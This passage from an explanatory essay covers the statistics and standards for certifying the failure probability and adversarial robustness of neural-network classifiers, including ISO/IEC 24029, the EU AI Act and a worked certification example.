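The other is redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote, it makes an error only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together once in a million inputs. But some inputs are harder than others. Suppose the hardest 1% of inputs cause all the failures, and each version fails on 10% of them. Each version still fails once in 1,000 inputs, but two given versions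 now fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if the failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment that supports this concern. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Several neural networks trained on similar photographs may also fail together, for instance if fog makes a sign hard for all of them to read. An engineer can test the voting system as a whole, but then she again has to count its very rare failures.

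Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion for a wider range of evidence. In their Bayesian analysis, an engineer who starts with no useful prior knowledge and sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without failing. A strong prior changes this, but it needs its own justification. If she requires a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand, she must essentially believe before the test starts that the system meets the requirement.

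A developer's track record adds surprisingly little evidence of reliability. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten systems, that is 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such a record with a long test without failures helps, but not nearly enough to demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

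### Replies that combine testing with other evidence

Participants in this debate agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how much weight to give the other evidence and whether a numerical claim is useful at all.

The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* to correct the common impression that they had set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴. Faster computers have also made very long simulated tests practical. Butler and Finelli had already shown how much this can shorten testing for a system that acts rarely. If a program receives one input per day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure falls from more than a million years to 1.3 years.

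Littlewood and Strigini point out that simulation shifts the engineer's doubt to the simulator and to the program that decides whether each answer is correct. For a perception model, she also has to show that simulated images resemble the ones the camera will record.

They also argue that good engineering practice and formal proofs are evidence for a different claim, that the system has no faults at all. They call the probability of this claim the probability of perfection, which is useful for systems with a long life. If the failure probability p is at most one in a million per input, a system that handles 10 million inputs may still fail ten times. But if an engineer is 95% sure that the system is perfect, she can put the chance of any failure at 5% or less, however many inputs it handles.

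A large neural network that classifies photographs is almost certainly not perfect, but a simple monitor running alongside it might be. Suppose the network fails on one input in 1,000, and a perfect monitor would catch every such failure. If the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the system fails on the next input with probability at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. She doesn't need to assume that the two fail on different inputs, because the monitor is either perfect or imperfect before any input arrives. If she is uncertain about the network's failure rate, she should check that a single mistake couldn't make both estimates wrong.

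Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that confidence in a claim should be treated formally, because engineers can rarely be certain that the claim is true. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that p is at most one in a million. In the worst case, the system always fails if she is wrong, so the chance that it fails on the next input could be as high as 1%. Her remaining 1% doubt accounts for almost all of that chance, so a smaller bound would help little without higher confidence. To limit the chance to one in 1,000, it would be enough for her to be 99.95% sure that p is at most 0.0005. These percentages are degrees of belief, and a confidence level from a test is not necessarily a degree of belief.

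A different approach is to design the system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a British nuclear industry guideline that nobody may assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. If the whole plant needs a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, separate safety equipment has to provide the remaining 1,000-fold reduction, and its designers have to justify any claim that it fails independently of the software.

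A certifier who can support only 10⁻⁴ should report 10⁻⁴, so that others can decide whether that is acceptable. Littlewood and Strigini say that even an argument showing limited grounds for confidence is valuable to the people who bear the risk, and this seems right for AI models too. They are replying both to practitioners who reject probabilities for design faults, because they think the numbers are unobtainable and tempt people to deceive themselves, and to others who have cited the impossibility of demonstrating 10⁻⁹ to defend certification without any such demonstration.

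### What standards and laws require

None of the official documents below requires a stated error margin or confidence level for a robustness figure.

The closest match is the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, from two international standards bodies. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that gives an overview of methods. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), is a full standard on formal methods, which prove robustness properties. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, dated December 2025. BSI, the British standards body, issued it in February 2026 as *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026).

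The draft of Part 3 from ISO/IEC (2025) requires developers to set a threshold before the assessment and justify it. A system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. This rule compares the threshold with the estimate, not with its upper limit, so a smaller test makes a bad model more likely to pass. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and the model's true failure rate is 0.002. The model has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 tests without a failure and an 82% chance of completing 100. The draft also requires test data that represent the intended use, but representative data don't remove sampling error.

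The draft also suggests measuring adversarial robustness by the misclassification rate under attacks such as FGSM or PGD. FGSM alone would be a very poor basis for approval, because models with masked gradients can easily pass it. The draft recommends using scores that fit an extreme value distribution to sampled slopes, such as CLEVER, only to compare models.

The draft would also help a certifier by requiring developers to regularly collect data from actual use and repeat the assessment with the same thresholds. It recommends a new check whenever deployment changes the network's arithmetic or software. Both measures address assumptions that can void a guarantee if they are false. The draft may still change before publication.

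Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in machinery. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article sets no failure probability, error margin or confidence level. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, gave August 2026 as the start of these duties, but an amendment has since moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

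Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on accuracy and robustness, among other subjects (*General FAQ*). CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted special measures to have these ready by the end of 2026. That date looks optimistic, because the German standards body DIN opened its project for the accuracy part, *AI trustworthiness framework*, only on 4 August 2026, and the cybersecurity standard, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is due to be published in January 2027. In the meantime, the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, offers a robustness guide, but it isn't legally binding.

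Littlewood and Strigini quote DO-178A, a 1985 guidance document for aircraft software. Its drafters looked for a way to set numerical limits on the probability of software errors but decided against setting any, because "currently available methods do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" to the necessary level. They gave rules for development and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini found the same approach in DO-178B, the successor to DO-178A.

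IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its strictest safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that a standard that must apply to all software is unlikely to require numerical reliability estimates, because reliability can be quantified for some software but probably not for all. He warns that developers who merely follow the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk. A certifier can still ask for a bound, which usually takes little work to obtain for a model that she can run a few thousand times.

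### Four kinds of evidence compared

The right evidence depends on where the disturbances come from and which model will be installed.

| Evidence | What it can show | Which model it covers | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack score | Robust accuracy on the tested inputs is at most this high | The attacked model | None for this upper limit; a safety claim would also need proof that no better attack exists | 3.6 to 61 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in one comparison with AutoAttack |
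| Bounded failure probability | p on the reference distribution is below a limit, at confidence 1 − δ | The tested model, of any size | Independent tests, inputs like those in use, a plan fixed in advance, correct recognition of failures | 2,995 clean tests for p ≤ 0.001 at 95%, and ten times as many for a limit ten times lower |
| Smoothed certificate | No change shorter than the certified radius alters the decision on this input, at confidence 1 − δ | Only the smoothed classifier | Correctly generated noise, and a norm that suits the expected disturbances | Typically 100,000 runs per certified input and about 100 per ordinary prediction |
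| Deterministic proof | No disturbance in the stated set alters the decision on this input | The network as the verifier represents it | The installed network computes as the verifier assumes, and the verifier has no bugs | From well under a second to longer than anyone can wait; not feasible for the largest networks |

A certifier can use an attack score to reject a model, but never to approve one. If a contract requires 60% robust accuracy and an attack leaves only 30% of a large test set correctly classified, the model fails the requirement even if other methods give more favourable evidence.

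A bounded failure probability is what the certifier needs for the conveyor camera, where the disturbances are dust and changing light. If strangers will try to fool a filter, she needs a certificate or a proof for the changes they can make, although it will cover only the inputs she checked. Smoothing can produce a new certificate for each input during use, if the system can wait for the result.

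An engineer can also combine these kinds of evidence by running a sound check on randomly drawn inputs, as Blohm and colleagues do. If a deterministic verifier proves all of 2,995 inputs robust at size r, she can state at 95% confidence that at most one input in 1,000 from that distribution is wrongly classified or has an adversarial example within r. She has to count any undecided input as a failure.

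### What a report must state

National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends that developers make explicit claims, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For a bounded estimate, a reader can check the number only if the report states:

- the quantity, the required value and the disturbance set;
- the exact model, including any smoothing, its numerical precision and the hardware;
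- the reference distribution, and how the tester drew independent samples from it;
- the number of tests and failures, with abstentions, unfinished checks and excluded results;
- the formula for the bound, the value of δ, and how many claims share it;
- the stopping rule, when the tester fixed it, and all earlier attempts;
- how the tester recognised a failure, and how often that method is wrong.

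A company that sells a road-sign classifier might report, "Our model is 99.95% robust. It failed only 2 of 4,000 tests, so it meets the required failure probability of 0.001 with 95% confidence."

The certifier can reject the conclusion from these two sentences alone. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit for 2 failures in 4,000 tests is 0.0016, above the required value. At this confidence level, two failures would be acceptable only in a planned test of about 6,300 inputs.

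She then asks for the missing items. The disturbances are random Gaussian noise, so the figure is not evidence of robustness to someone putting stickers on a sign. The 4,000 images are video frames from 400 drives, so they may amount to only about 400 independent tests. In that case, the lowest possible upper bound on p would be about 0.0075, even if the system had no failures.

The company's handling of its stopping rule is a more serious problem. It had planned 2,995 tests with no failures allowed, but it kept testing after a failure, even though the model had then failed the planned test. The company also tested a 32-bit version of the network, while the cars will run a compressed 8-bit version that nobody has compared with it.

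None of this shows that the classifier is unsafe, but the certifier withholds approval and agrees on a new test plan with the company. The company will test the 8-bit version on one frame from each of about 16,960 drives, with at most ten failures allowed. If the true failure probability is 0.0005, the classifier has a 77% chance of passing.
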